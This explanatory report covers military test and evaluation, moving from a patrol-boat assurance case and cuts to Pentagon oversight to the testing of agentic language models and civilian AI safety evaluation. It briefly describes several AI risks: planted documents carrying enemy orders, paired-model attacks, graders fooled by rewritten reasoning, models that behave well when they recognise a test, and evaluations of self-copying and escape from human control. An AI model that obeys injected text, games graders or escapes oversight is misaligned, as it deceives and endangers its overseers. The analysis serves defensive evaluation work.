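Whoever approves a system accepts the remaining risk on behalf of its operators and anyone nearby. In military safety practice, more serious risks need a more senior official's approval, and some autonomous weapons also need the senior review described earlier.

The official needs to know how many boats will operate and for how long, as well as the failure rate per hour. At the illustrative rate of one collision in 50,000 hours, a single patrol boat running continuously would have a collision about every six years, while twenty identical boats would have three or four a year. An official might accept the risk from one boat but not from twenty.

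The estimate is also uncertain. If the boats have run for 15,000 hours in tests without a collision, the tests show with 95 percent confidence only that the boats average no more than one collision per 5,000 hours. At that rate, twenty boats running continuously would have about 35 collisions a year. The approval should therefore state how high the risk could plausibly be, what conditions it covers, and when it expires.

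### An assurance case for the patrol boat

An assurance case sets out why the evidence supports approval, so that the official and any critics can check each step. It starts with a claim specific enough for evidence to disprove. For the patrol boat, the claim might be that it breaks its separation rule in no more than one in 1,000 encounters when waves are no higher than one meter and visibility is at least 500 meters. The wave limit has dropped from two meters to one because the boat brakes too slowly in high waves.

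The engineers then divide the claim into sub-claims and attach evidence to each. All the evidence here is invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. The detector reports every vessel within 250 meters, in two seconds or less. | 3,000 harbor encounters without a missed vessel |
| 2. Given those reports, the steering software stops the boat or moves it clear in time. | A mathematical proof, and braking trials in waves of up to one meter |
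| 3. If the steering software gives a dangerous command, the monitor overrides it in time. | A proof about the monitor, and 400 trials with deliberately bad commands |
| 4. The boat returns to its berth when conditions exceed its limits. | Simulations, and 30 live trials in worsening weather |
| 5. Operators notice when a stopped boat is in a ferry's path, and act in time. | Trials with sailors and planted faults |

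The argument is the explanation of why these sub-claims are enough. The boat can break the rule if it misses a vessel, responds badly to one it has detected, or sails in conditions that the tests didn't cover. Sub-claims 1, 2 and 4 deal with these possibilities, while 3 and 5 describe backups. Without the argument, the official could not easily tell from the test reports what was missing.

Small doubts about the sub-claims add up. If each of the five independently has a 95 percent chance of being true, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77 percent.

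### Attacking the weakest link

Engineers who write an assurance case tend to look for evidence in its favor, so someone else should look for reasons to doubt it, which specialists call "defeaters". For example, a reviewer might find that some evidence is wrong, or that it is right but doesn't support the claim.

The first sub-claim looks strong because 3,000 encounters without a miss support a claim of 99.9 percent reliability at 95 percent confidence. But suppose a reviewer reads the logs and finds that only 12 of the encounters involved kayaks, because the team tested in winter. Twelve successes support a claim of only about 78 percent reliability at the same confidence level, so the detector could be missing 22 percent of kayaks. If kayaks make up 5 percent of encounters in summer and every miss breaks the rule, the boat could fail in 11 encounters per 1,000, which is eleven times the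 limit.

The monitor may not help. It has its own radar, but a plastic kayak low in the water reflects radar weakly, and the 400 trials tested whether the monitor could override bad commands near large vessels. The operator may not see the kayak either if the boat's camera provides the only view.

The navy could run more kayak trials, but it would need 149 without a failure to show that the boat fails with no more than 2 percent of kayaks. Even a 2 percent failure rate with kayaks would use up the whole allowance of one failure in 1,000 encounters. The navy could also add a better sensor, or it could narrow the claim by keeping the boat in its berth while kayaks are out, though this wouldn't strengthen the evidence. An official could also accept the higher risk openly. Approving the original case without noticing the gap would carry the same risk.

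### Licensing a system for particular tasks

Task-based certification makes this kind of narrowing routine. Officials license a system for stated tasks under stated conditions, much as a motorcycle license doesn't entitle its holder to drive a truck. For the patrol boat, the licenses might look like this:

| Task | Evidence so far | License |
|---|---|---|
| Watch the harbor mouth by day, with no kayaks out | 3,000 encounters, no failures | One operator may supervise four boats |
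| Watch the harbor mouth at night | 300 encounters, no failures | One operator for each boat |
| Watch the harbor mouth with kayaks out | 12 encounters, no failures | Only with a crewed launch alongside |
| Patrol outside the harbor | None | Not licensed |

The navy gets a useful boat sooner, and sailors gain experience with it while testers work on the harder tasks. But someone has to enforce the limits. The boat's detector may miss kayaks, so the harbor office would have to tell the operator when they are out.

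Conditions can also change during a task. A boat licensed for daylight may still be at the harbor mouth at dusk, so testers need to cover the change from one task to the next. Because a software update may remove an ability the boat had when it passed its test, each license should name a software version and state what evidence a new version needs.

### Predicting improvement with growth curves

A performance growth curve shows how a system improves as engineers test it and fix its faults. Planners can use one to estimate when the boat might qualify for a harder task.

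Suppose a failure means that the operator has to take over. In one common model, the average time between failures, M, grows with the total test time, T:

M = M₁ × (T/T₁)^α

M₁ is the average at an early time T₁, and α measures how quickly the system improves. If the patrol boat has 10 failures in its first 100 hours and 40 in its first 1,000, M₁ is 10 hours and M rises to 25 hours. Multiplying the test time by 10 multiplies M by 2.5, so α is log 2.5 / log 10, or about 0.4.

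That average includes early failures whose causes engineers have since fixed. The model's estimate for the current boat is M/(1 − α), or about 42 hours. If the navy wants 100 hours between failures and the trend continues, the boat will need about 9,100 hours of testing in total. With one boat running nonstop, the remaining 8,100 hours would take 11 months.

The trend may not continue, because engineers usually fix the easy faults first and retraining a neural network can introduce new ones. The curve also rises if testers move to easier conditions, even if the boat hasn't improved, so they should plot each task separately and keep the mix of conditions steady. A forecast also can't replace a test of the finished version. To show with 95 percent confidence that this version averages at least 100 hours between failures, testers would have to run it for about 300 hours without a failure.

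### Why independent reviewers exist

The people who write an assurance case usually work for the program that wants the system approved. They choose the claim and the tests, and they know more about the system than the official deciding whether to field it. An outside reviewer can ask what the tests covered without worrying about the program's schedule.

Congress created the operational test office in 1983 after malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam, test failures of the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun, and other problems, according to a letter from members of the armed services committees published by Senator Warren's office (2026). By law, the office reports directly to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense. It cannot stop the department from fielding a weapon. Its influence comes from approving test plans, reporting its findings, and getting senior officials to listen.

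### Cuts to the operational test office

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to cut its civilian staff and eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. He claimed in his memo the changes would save $300 million a year and remove "bureaucratic overhead", as reported in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

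The office went from 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled, to 30. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, gives the changes by area:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
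| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The rows for May 2025 add up to 89, not 126. Military Times described two directorates that the office abolished, which may account for the difference. By January 2026 the office had recovered to 45 positions, a little over a third of the original 126. The cyber area had regained most of its positions, but the land area had only five of its original 19.

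The office also lost its senior civilian deputies. According to Military Times, they ranked roughly level with two-star generals, which had helped the office deal with the services as an equal. Lower-ranking staff took on the deputies' work in addition to their own.

The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after ranging from 237 to 266 in the previous four years. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been canceled, and removing those could be harmless. The office removed others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. Staffing fell faster than the list, so programs per authorized civilian position rose from about two to nearly four. This ratio is only a rough measure of workload, because the positions include administrative staff and exclude military staff.

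Oversight is thinnest for the middle tier of acquisition, the department's faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding. In February 2026, the oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, according to GAO findings quoted by Senator Warren's office. Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to increase oversight of them. This single count isn't enough to tell whether the staff cuts reduced coverage. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the testing office to oversee these programs.

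The office's program reviewers told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. They feared that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls" and that the services might use the middle tier to avoid some testing requirements.

The lost positions and the interrupted access to data are established. The danger to troops is a reasonable inference, but GAO did not identify a faulty weapon that had reached them because of the cuts. The lack of a known case is weak evidence that the cuts were safe, since an office with fewer reviewers is less likely to find such a weapon. The benefits are uncertain too. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but according to the lawmakers' letter, the department had not given Congress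 an analysis justifying the reorganization as of May 2026.

### Removing the annual reports from public view

Outsiders used to learn about weapons' problems from the office's annual reports. On 30 July 2026, the office's director, Amy Henninger, restricted access to 25 years of these unclassified reports, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Readers now need a military access card, which requires an FBI background check.

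The department said adversaries could use AI "to compile disparate, unclassified data points into highly detailed vulnerability profiles". This is plausible. One report might mention that a radar struggles in heavy rain, and another might list the ships that carry it. Software can search thousands of pages for such connections far more cheaply than analysts can. But the old reports were public for years and adversaries had plenty of time to copy them, so restricting future reports would protect more information than hiding old ones.

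Critics say the department is also breaking the law. The lawmakers' letter quotes a statute requiring that Congress receive an unclassified version that needs no "safeguarding or dissemination controls". Greg Williams of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Bloomberg that a 2011 law also requires the department to post such reports online.

The restriction makes it harder to find out whether the staff cuts have caused harm. A journalist who suspects that a drone failed its tests can no longer read what the testers wrote unless someone with access shares it. Congress has other ways to get the information, but researchers, most journalists and many lawyers for potential whistleblowers do not.

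### Oversight of AI projects

The Responsible AI Division of the Chief Digital and AI Office also has too few staff. Its job is to speed up the use of AI by building trust through testing and monitoring, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026. By February, the department had reported 378 uses of AI, but the division had filled only three of its ten authorized positions.

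Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI remained incomplete in April 2026. A council for sharing solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Four of the department's organizations told GAO that more collaboration could have eased problems they had during that period.

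GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects. Besides the gaps in requirements and monitoring described earlier, the survey found that six of the ten project teams had identified risks in using their system in operations, according to KJZZ. Identifying risks isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a team that looks carefully will usually find some. The other projects could be safer, at an earlier stage, or less thoroughly examined. Most of the ten reported at least initial steps toward oversight and the department's tenets, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

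In GAO's sample of ten, three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system. GAO did not choose the ten at random, but even a random sample with this result would be consistent with a department-wide rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

The department agreed to give the council a charter and address the staffing shortage, but had done neither by 22 October, according to KJZZ. Officials had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while their office was being restructured.

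### The case for moving faster

Hegseth has said the department means to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", according to Military Times. In other words, it would accept more failed or wasteful programs so that troops get useful weapons sooner. Delay can also lead to deaths, for example if sailors have to patrol a dangerous harbor themselves while an uncrewed boat waits for approval.

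A simple calculation shows when more testing is worthwhile. Suppose that in wartime the crewed patrols lose one sailor every ten months on average. Three more months of testing would then lead to an expected 0.3 deaths. Suppose also that the boat has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden fault that would kill four people before anyone corrected it, and that the tests have a 50 percent chance of finding it. The tests would then prevent an expected 0.1 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.2 deaths. On these invented numbers, the navy should field the boat now.

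In peacetime, if the patrols lose one sailor every 100 months, the delay leads to only 0.03 expected deaths, and the tests are worth it. They are also worth it in wartime if the chance of a hidden fault is 20 percent rather than 10. The right decision therefore depends on the estimated chance of a fault. Independent reviewers help make that estimate, so cutting their number makes it harder to know when speed is justified.

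Some delays provide no safety benefit. If four services each spend three months reviewing the same documents about the same gun, they use a year of staff time and may learn little after the first review. Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 partly targets this problem. According to ExecutiveGov, when another part of the government has already cleared a component, use or test result, approvers must use the existing documentation to speed up approval for commanders facing the same threat. When tests suggest low or manageable risk, approvers must issue interim or conditional approvals while others finish the paperwork.

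Interim approval and reused evidence are both compatible with careful testing. An interim approval works like a limited license. Reused evidence is sound only where conditions are similar, but commanders facing the same threat may be in places as different as a desert and a harbor.

The memo also makes it easier to approve a system than to reject it. It reasonably requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. But anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the department's counter-drone task force, and ExecutiveGov describes no similar duty for approvals. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version of the memo, dated 5 November, tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". An official with doubts may therefore find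 it easier to approve the system. Requiring a short explanation for both decisions would remove that bias without adding much delay.

Critics of the wider push for speed argue that it can increase the risk to troops as well as to programs. If a program skips a test, the crew may discover in combat a fault that the test would have caught. Testing is also not the only cause of delay. In its annual weapons assessment for 2026, GAO found that the department still struggled to deliver technology quickly and within budget. According to MeriTalk, some of the fast-route programs GAO reviewed were ending without producing anything ready to field. GAO recommended that programs start with mature technology or develop immature technology separately.

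Testing can also be sped up without weakening it. In December 2025, GAO recommended involving testers when programs plan their purchases, testing repeatedly in smaller steps, and getting continuous input from users. Like the modified V, these changes would catch faults while they are easier to fix. The department fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five, and rejected one. According to the lawmakers' letter, it had addressed none of them by August 2026.

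### Monitoring after fielding

Approval depends on assumptions that may stop being true. A new ferry route can change the harbor's traffic, salt can corrode the boat's sensors, and a software update can change how the boat behaves. Monitoring after fielding checks whether the assurance case still holds.

The most obvious measure is the failure rate. Suppose the patrol boat breaks its separation rule in one encounter in 1,000, the rate its assurance case allows, and has 1,200 encounters a month. It will average 1.2 failures a month, but some months will have more by chance. If the navy investigates whenever a month has five or more failures, it will have a false alarm in about 0.8 percent of months.

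This rule detects a large change fairly quickly. If the failure rate rises to five in 1,000, there is about a 71 percent chance of an alarm in the first month. If the rate only doubles, the chance is under 10 percent a month, and the navy will take about ten months on average to notice. Combining records from ten identical boats shortens this delay considerably. With an alarm set at 22 combined failures a month, the navy has roughly a two-in-three chance of noticing a doubling within a month, and false alarms are about as rare as before. This works only if the boats run the same software, and a local problem in one harbor could still go unnoticed in the combined total.

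Engineers can get earlier warnings from events that are more common than failures, such as passes at less than 75 meters, sudden stops and operator takeovers. They can also track operating conditions. If the assurance case assumes that kayaks make up 5 percent of encounters and the real share reaches 15 percent, engineers need to reassess the evidence even if nothing has gone wrong.

If the detector misses a kayak and the boat passes it at 20 meters, the boat's own log may show no vessel nearby. The navy therefore needs a separate source of information, such as a radar on shore or reports from kayakers and ferry captains, and should compare a random sample of the boat's records with it.

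Someone must also have the authority to act on the results. If a fault affects only one task, the navy might suspend the license for that task and let the boat continue its other work. If an update introduced the fault, the navy might restore the previous version. Before fielding the boat, it should decide how many failures trigger each step, because a commander who is short of patrols will have good reasons to wait for more data before acting.

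## Testing language models and agents for military command

The patrol boat has a narrow job, and testers can check its logs to see whether it keeps its distance. A language model, which produces text in response to text, can attempt almost any task described in words, and many of those tasks have no single right answer. The US military now wants to use such models as agents, meaning programs that pursue a goal over many steps, choosing their own actions and operating other software. The department's rules for operational testing should cover these systems but do not.

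### The gap in the test rules

The December 2024 Department of Defense manual excludes reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. Language models fall under two of these exclusions because they are generative AI and developers usually train them partly by reinforcement learning. In July 2026 the official list, the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the manual's original date and no later change. A program office should check for a newer revision.

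Agents must still be tested despite the exclusion, because the general instruction on operational testing applies to them. A separate manual on testing software, issued on the same day, presumably applies too. But testers lack a procedure designed for these models. The 2024 manual relies heavily on hidden datasets, which work well when each item has a known answer, such as whether a photograph contains a kayak. A campaign plan has no single right answer, since two competent staffs can write different plans that are both good.

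The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) issues the department's guidance on testing AI. In February 2024 it was working with Scale AI on a framework for testing large language models, with benchmarks built around military uses, according to CDO Magazine (2024). The office also published general frameworks for testing AI, which it described as a first step toward more detailed guidebooks.

Two days after the manual took effect, the office released a toolkit for generative AI, described in CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024). It guides project leaders through each stage of development and adds 33 tools for risks specific to generative AI. A prescreening guide helps them decide whether they need generative AI at all. For example, a language model is the wrong tool for calculating the patrol boat's stopping distance, because a short formula gives it exactly.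 The toolkit is a resource for projects and does not supply the missing operational test procedure.

Language models have spread quickly through the Defense Department. About 1.2 million defense employees had used Google's chatbot for unclassified work since December 2025, but only about 26,000 (roughly 2 percent) had completed AI training, according to a March 2026 report in Persian, Mehr News Agency's *گوگل عاملهای هوش مصنوعی به پنتاگون میدهد*. Employees could also build their own agents by describing them in ordinary language. A defense intelligence official said that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge, according to Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026).

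### Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the department announced Agent Network, one of seven leading projects in its January AI strategy. Its agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. CDAO leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe, and Central and South America. The contractors include Palantir, whose software underlies the military's Maven Smart System, and Lumbra, a newer company. The first uses involve military decision-making and predictive targeting, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*.

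The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. It also said that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The announcement does not specify any tests or the results that the agents must achieve.

According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), the project in the January strategy covered everything from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it. That scope fits the June promise if agents prepare each step and people approve it.

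When commanders give approval only at the end, however, the agents still make many of the decisions. If the agents consider 40 possible courses of action and show the commander three, they have already rejected 37. A test of how well commanders choose from the list would not reveal whether the best option was missing. To check for that, testers would need to have experienced planners work on the same problem separately, and then compare the results.

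Army Cyber Command says it is giving its own agents more independence in small steps. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said staff check the agents' work daily and decide which tasks still need a human, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). This gradual approach resembles licensing the patrol boat for one task at a time. In October 2026, every task still had a human in the loop.

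The same command is also seeking an attack agent, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE, that "must operate with minimal human oversight". It would copy itself to other devices on an enemy network and report back as little as possible, according to Help Net Security. Nobody outside the program knows whether a working version exists. Operators could hardly supervise such an agent after release, so nearly all the evidence for its safety would have to come from tests done beforehand.

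### Eight assumptions behind ordinary tests

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined how much confidence current test methods can justify in agents like these. They extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents, mainly from the US, the UK and NATO, and interviewed a dozen specialists. They asked what must be true of a system for each practice to produce a meaningful result, and found eight assumptions in four groups.

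| Group | What testers assume | How an agent can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort behavior into classes and sample each class. | It combines actions in ways nobody listed. |
| Specifiability | They know what inputs the system will receive. | It chooses its own sources while running. |
| Specifiability | The set of connected systems is fixed. | It gains tools or helper agents after approval. |
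| Stability | Repeated trials are independent samples of the same process. | Small early differences grow, and memory carries over between runs. |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until someone changes the system. | Its memory alters its behavior with no new software version. |
| Stability | The objective stays the same. | It reorders its priorities as events unfold. |
| Composability | Tests of the parts help predict the whole. | Agents send one another free text that no specification covers. |
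| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to stop it. | It acts quickly, adapts, and delegates work out of sight. |

Sorting an agent's behavior into classes is hard. For example, an agent could move a maintenance unit between two support areas, or it could move the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester might classify both as "unit reassignment" and sample only the maintenance move, which is harmless.

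Letting an agent choose its own sources also gives an enemy a way to manipulate it. A language model can mistake text in a retrieved document for an instruction, so an enemy could plant a document containing an order. A check of the document's format wouldn't catch the order.

Richard and colleagues conclude that agents weaken all eight assumptions. In an assurance case, this weakens the argument linking the evidence to the claim. A system could pass every required test, and the results could be accurate, but evaluators would still have little reason to expect the same behavior in the field.

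### A planning agent at work

One of their five scenarios involves an agent that helps a headquarters plan a campaign. The details below are invented.

A commander asks for a plan to keep a strait open to merchant ships for ten days. A lead agent divides the work among three helper agents, one each for strikes, supplies and reconnaissance. The strike agent puts all six warships in the north from day two. The supply agent schedules two of them to refuel in the south on day three, and the reconnaissance agent assigns the same two to watch the southern entrance until day five.

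Each helper's plan is workable by itself, but together the plans need the same two ships in the north and the south at once. Testing the helpers separately would not find the fault, because it appears only when the lead agent combines their work. Human staff officers might have noticed it while talking to one another, but the lead agent has replaced those conversations. Testers could require a short program that rejects any plan with a ship in two places on the same day. It would catch this error, but it would not catch a bad plan that is consistent.

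The planner also stores information from earlier sessions. Suppose it inferred from an old report that a southern port was open, stored this as a fact, and still relies on it a week later. The software version hasn't changed, so nothing triggers a new test. If the planner labels each stored entry with its source, testers can remove the entry about the port, run the planner again, and see whether the plan changes.

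On day four, intelligence arrives about a missile battery on the coast, and the planner puts attacking the battery ahead of escorting merchant ships. The change may be sensible, or the planner may have misread the commander's intent. The new plan would look the same either way, so testers need a record of which report led to the change, and an officer who knows the commander's intent has to judge whether the change was justified.

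Finally, the planner can recommend different plans from the same inputs. Suppose testers run it 50 times from the same starting point, and it recommends a northern deployment 31 times and a southern one 19 times. At those rates, two headquarters using the same software on the same problem would get different recommendations about 47 percent of the time. Both plans may be good, but forces that need to coordinate would have to settle on one.

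### Why twenty steps differ from one answer

An agent that is usually right at each step can still fail often on long tasks. If a task has 20 independent steps and the agent has a 99 percent chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent.

| Success rate of each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
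| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

For 20 independent steps to succeed together 99 percent of the time, each one would have to succeed about 99.95 percent of the time.

In practice the steps are not independent, which can make the true figure higher or lower. It is higher if failures cluster in difficult missions. Suppose nine missions in ten are easy, with 99.9 percent success at each step, and one in ten is hard, with 90.9 percent. The average is still 99 percent, but about 90 percent of missions now finish without an error. Nearly all the easy missions succeed, but about 85 percent of the hard ones fail, and those may be the missions where a commander most needs the agent. An agent that catches and repairs half of its mistakes would also complete about 90 percent of missions, because its effective failure rate would fall to 0.5 percent a step.

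Dependence alone cannot easily make the result much worse. If every step succeeds in 99 percent of missions, at least 80 percent of missions must be error-free, even if no two failures fall in the same mission. The greater danger is that the 99 percent figure is wrong. Testers may have measured each step separately with clean inputs, whereas in a real mission the later steps work from the agent's own earlier output. If the last ten steps succeed only 97 percent of the time under those conditions, the overall success rate falls to about 67 percent.

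Testers therefore need to run whole missions. Under the formula for trials without failure, they would need 299 planning sessions without a failure to show 99 percent reliability. If an expert takes two hours to grade each plan, grading would take almost 600 hours for one version of the agent with one set of starting memories.

### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues think the public record cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable". They propose ten narrower claims that an assurance case might support as methods mature.

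| Claim | What the evidence would have to show | An obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded mission | The agent is trustworthy in one stated role and setting. | An enemy can push events outside that setting. |
| Correct path | Testers can recognize an unsafe plan even if the final answer looks fine. | Reviewing every step is slow and expensive. |
| Enforceable constraints | Software checks dangerous actions against rules before the agent takes them. | Broad goals are hard to turn into precise rules. |
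| Discrimination | Testers can tell a real change in behavior from normal variation. | Good averages can hide severe instability in particular cases. |
| Diagnosis | They can find what caused a change and judge whether it was justified. | Logs show which memories the agent used, not which one mattered. |
| Correction | A correction reaches everything that relied on the error, in time. | Harm can build up before every copy is corrected. |
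| Composition | They can measure how a team of agents differs from its members. | The number of possible arrangements grows quickly. |
| Interfaces | They can observe and test the messages between agents. | The messages have no fixed specification. |
| Attribution and propagation | They can trace a failure to its origin and see how errors spread. | A well-formed message can still be wrong. |
| Emergence | They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group. | Nobody has validated the warning thresholds. |

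Some experimental evidence supports the claims about groups of agents. Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output less than 3 percent of the time when attacking either of two language models alone, but 43 percent of the time when combining them. The experiment shows that testing each member of a group separately is not enough, but it doesn't predict how often a military team of agents would fail, because the attacker assembled the pair deliberately.

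AI graders could reduce the cost of reviewing every step, but testers would have to validate the graders too. Richard and colleagues cite another study in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, increased graders' false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. They recommend using AI graders to explore and sort results rather than to certify a system.

Some evidence can come only from using an agent in service, so under this proposal officials would regularly renew the decision to field it. Where tests can't settle a question, they would set a date on which the existing evidence expires and make someone responsible for the remaining risk. One way to monitor a fielded agent is to keep a frozen copy of the version first approved, give it a sample of the same live inputs, and investigate when the two agents' outputs differ.

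None of the ten claims covers supervisability. The team left it out because measuring it requires experiments with human operators, which were outside the review, and because evaluators must measure how an agent normally behaves before they can judge whether operators trust it the right amount. This is a large omission for Agent Network, since the department's main public assurance is that commanders stay in charge.

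The approval rate is a poor substitute, because officers who accept 98 percent of an agent's recommendations may have stopped reading them. Testers could plant bad recommendations to see whether officers catch them, as they would plant faults on the patrol boat.

### Where the review is open to challenge

Richard and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no agents and inferred the problems from descriptions of agents and of test methods. They also acknowledge that classified programs may have solved problems that appear unsolved in the public record, and that public documents leave out much of what experienced testers do informally. Many of the remedies they discuss come from papers that have not yet been peer reviewed, and nobody has validated them in a military headquarters.

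The review's conclusion that agents weaken all eight assumptions also depends on how engineers build the agent. An agent with a fixed list of tools, no helpers, and a memory that engineers erase after every session would avoid several of the problems. It would be less useful, since it would have to start planning again each session, but a program office could reasonably accept that in exchange for clearer evidence. The review allows for this choice because it treats agency as a matter of degree.

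The argument about repeated trials is weaker than the others. The steps within a mission depend on one another, but that doesn't make separate missions dependent. If testers restore the same starting memory before every run and count each whole mission as one trial, the usual statistical methods still apply. Memory that persists between missions does make them dependent, but testers already have to correct for related trials, such as the patrol boat's encounters on the same day. It is harder to decide which starting memories represent an agent that has been in service for six months.

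These objections narrow the conclusion but don't overturn it. The department would still need to show that the agents it fields resemble the ones it tested, and the public description of Agent Network doesn't explain how the department will do that.

### The dispute over Anthropic's models

In 2026 the department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were in a dispute partly over whether current models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons. According to Mehr News Agency, Anthropic refused to remove safeguards on the use of its products for domestic surveillance and weapons, and the department rapidly expanded its work with other AI companies afterward. By May the department had announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, for classified work such as planning operations and targeting weapons. Anthropic was not among them, according to *البنتاغون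 يعزز ترسانته الرقمية بشراكات سرية*, a report in the Saudi newspaper Okaz.

The refusal and the contracts are not evidence about reliability, because a supplier can withhold a model, and a buyer can sign for one, regardless of how it would perform in a test. An objection based on reliability should weaken as models improve and tests confirm it, but an objection to machines choosing whom to attack would remain even if the machines made no mistakes.

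In 2025, Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP, made a more theoretical case against relying on language models. According to Defense One, he argued that a model does only a limited amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so it will make things up when a task needs more. This is a reason for caution with a model working alone, but an agent can pass calculations to ordinary software. The argument also doesn't establish which military tasks exceed the limit.

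How reliable a model must be also depends on what people do with its output. Suppose a model wrongly identifies one target in 100. If an officer reviews each identification and catches 80 percent of the errors, one identification in 500 is still wrong after review. If the officer is overloaded and catches only 20 percent, the error rate is one in 125, not much better than with no review. Testers would have to measure how many errors officers catch at the pace of a real operation.

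## How military testing and civilian AI safety evaluation compare

Companies that supply language models to the Defense Department also test those models for dangers unrelated to any particular mission, and government institutes and independent groups do some of this testing. These civilian evaluators use much of the same vocabulary as military testers and face many of the same problems, but federal law requires far less of them. Some also check whether a system behaves well because it has recognized that it is being tested, a problem military testers have rarely had to consider.

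### What civilian evaluators look for

Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. There are three main kinds of test:

- Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into computer networks or help someone make a biological weapon.
- Alignment tests look for behavior that the developer did not intend, such as cheating or concealing mistakes.
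- Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to defeat the protections against misuse.

AI companies use evaluation results in safety frameworks, policies that set precautions for each level of capability. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" threshold for AI that improves itself. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, reported in June that it did not believe OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol met this threshold. In an earlier evaluation, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered the dangers that a model might automate AI research and that it might copy itself and escape human control.

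Governments test models too. The UK does this through its AI Security Institute, and the US through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI and the UK institute have also jointly assessed the hacking abilities of another model, Kimi K3, according to NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* page.

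A patrol boat passes its trials by succeeding at its task, but in a dangerous-capability test, the reassuring result is that the model fails. A weak test can produce that result as easily as a weak model can. Suppose a model can break into a test network in 5 percent of attempts. Evaluators who let it try ten times have a 60 percent chance of seeing no break-in. They would need 59 attempts without a success to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 5 percent, and even then, better instructions or tools might raise it. A program office that tests its boat too little lacks the evidence for approval, whereas a developer that tests too little for dangerous abilities gets results that look reassuring.

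Averages are also a poor guide to how well a model's safeguards work. If they stop 99.9 percent of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 3,000 times has about a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once. People trying to misuse a model search for its weaknesses, unlike the ferries an autonomous boat encounters, so safeguard tests have more in common with the military's live fire and cyber tests than with ordinary reliability trials.

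### NIST and the word TEVV

NIST uses the term TEVV in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. The framework adapts the OECD's diagram of the AI lifecycle to stress TEVV at every stage. The TEVV tasks in *Appendix A* range from checking assumptions during design to tracking errors and incidents in operation. The modified V model in the 2015 strategy similarly moved verification and validation into the early stages.

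The two approaches differ over who should be independent of whom. NIST recommends that the people who verify and validate a system ideally be different from those who test and evaluate it. The military mainly separates operational testers from the program manager. A company could follow NIST's advice with two teams that report to the same executive, and both would be under the same pressure to release the system.

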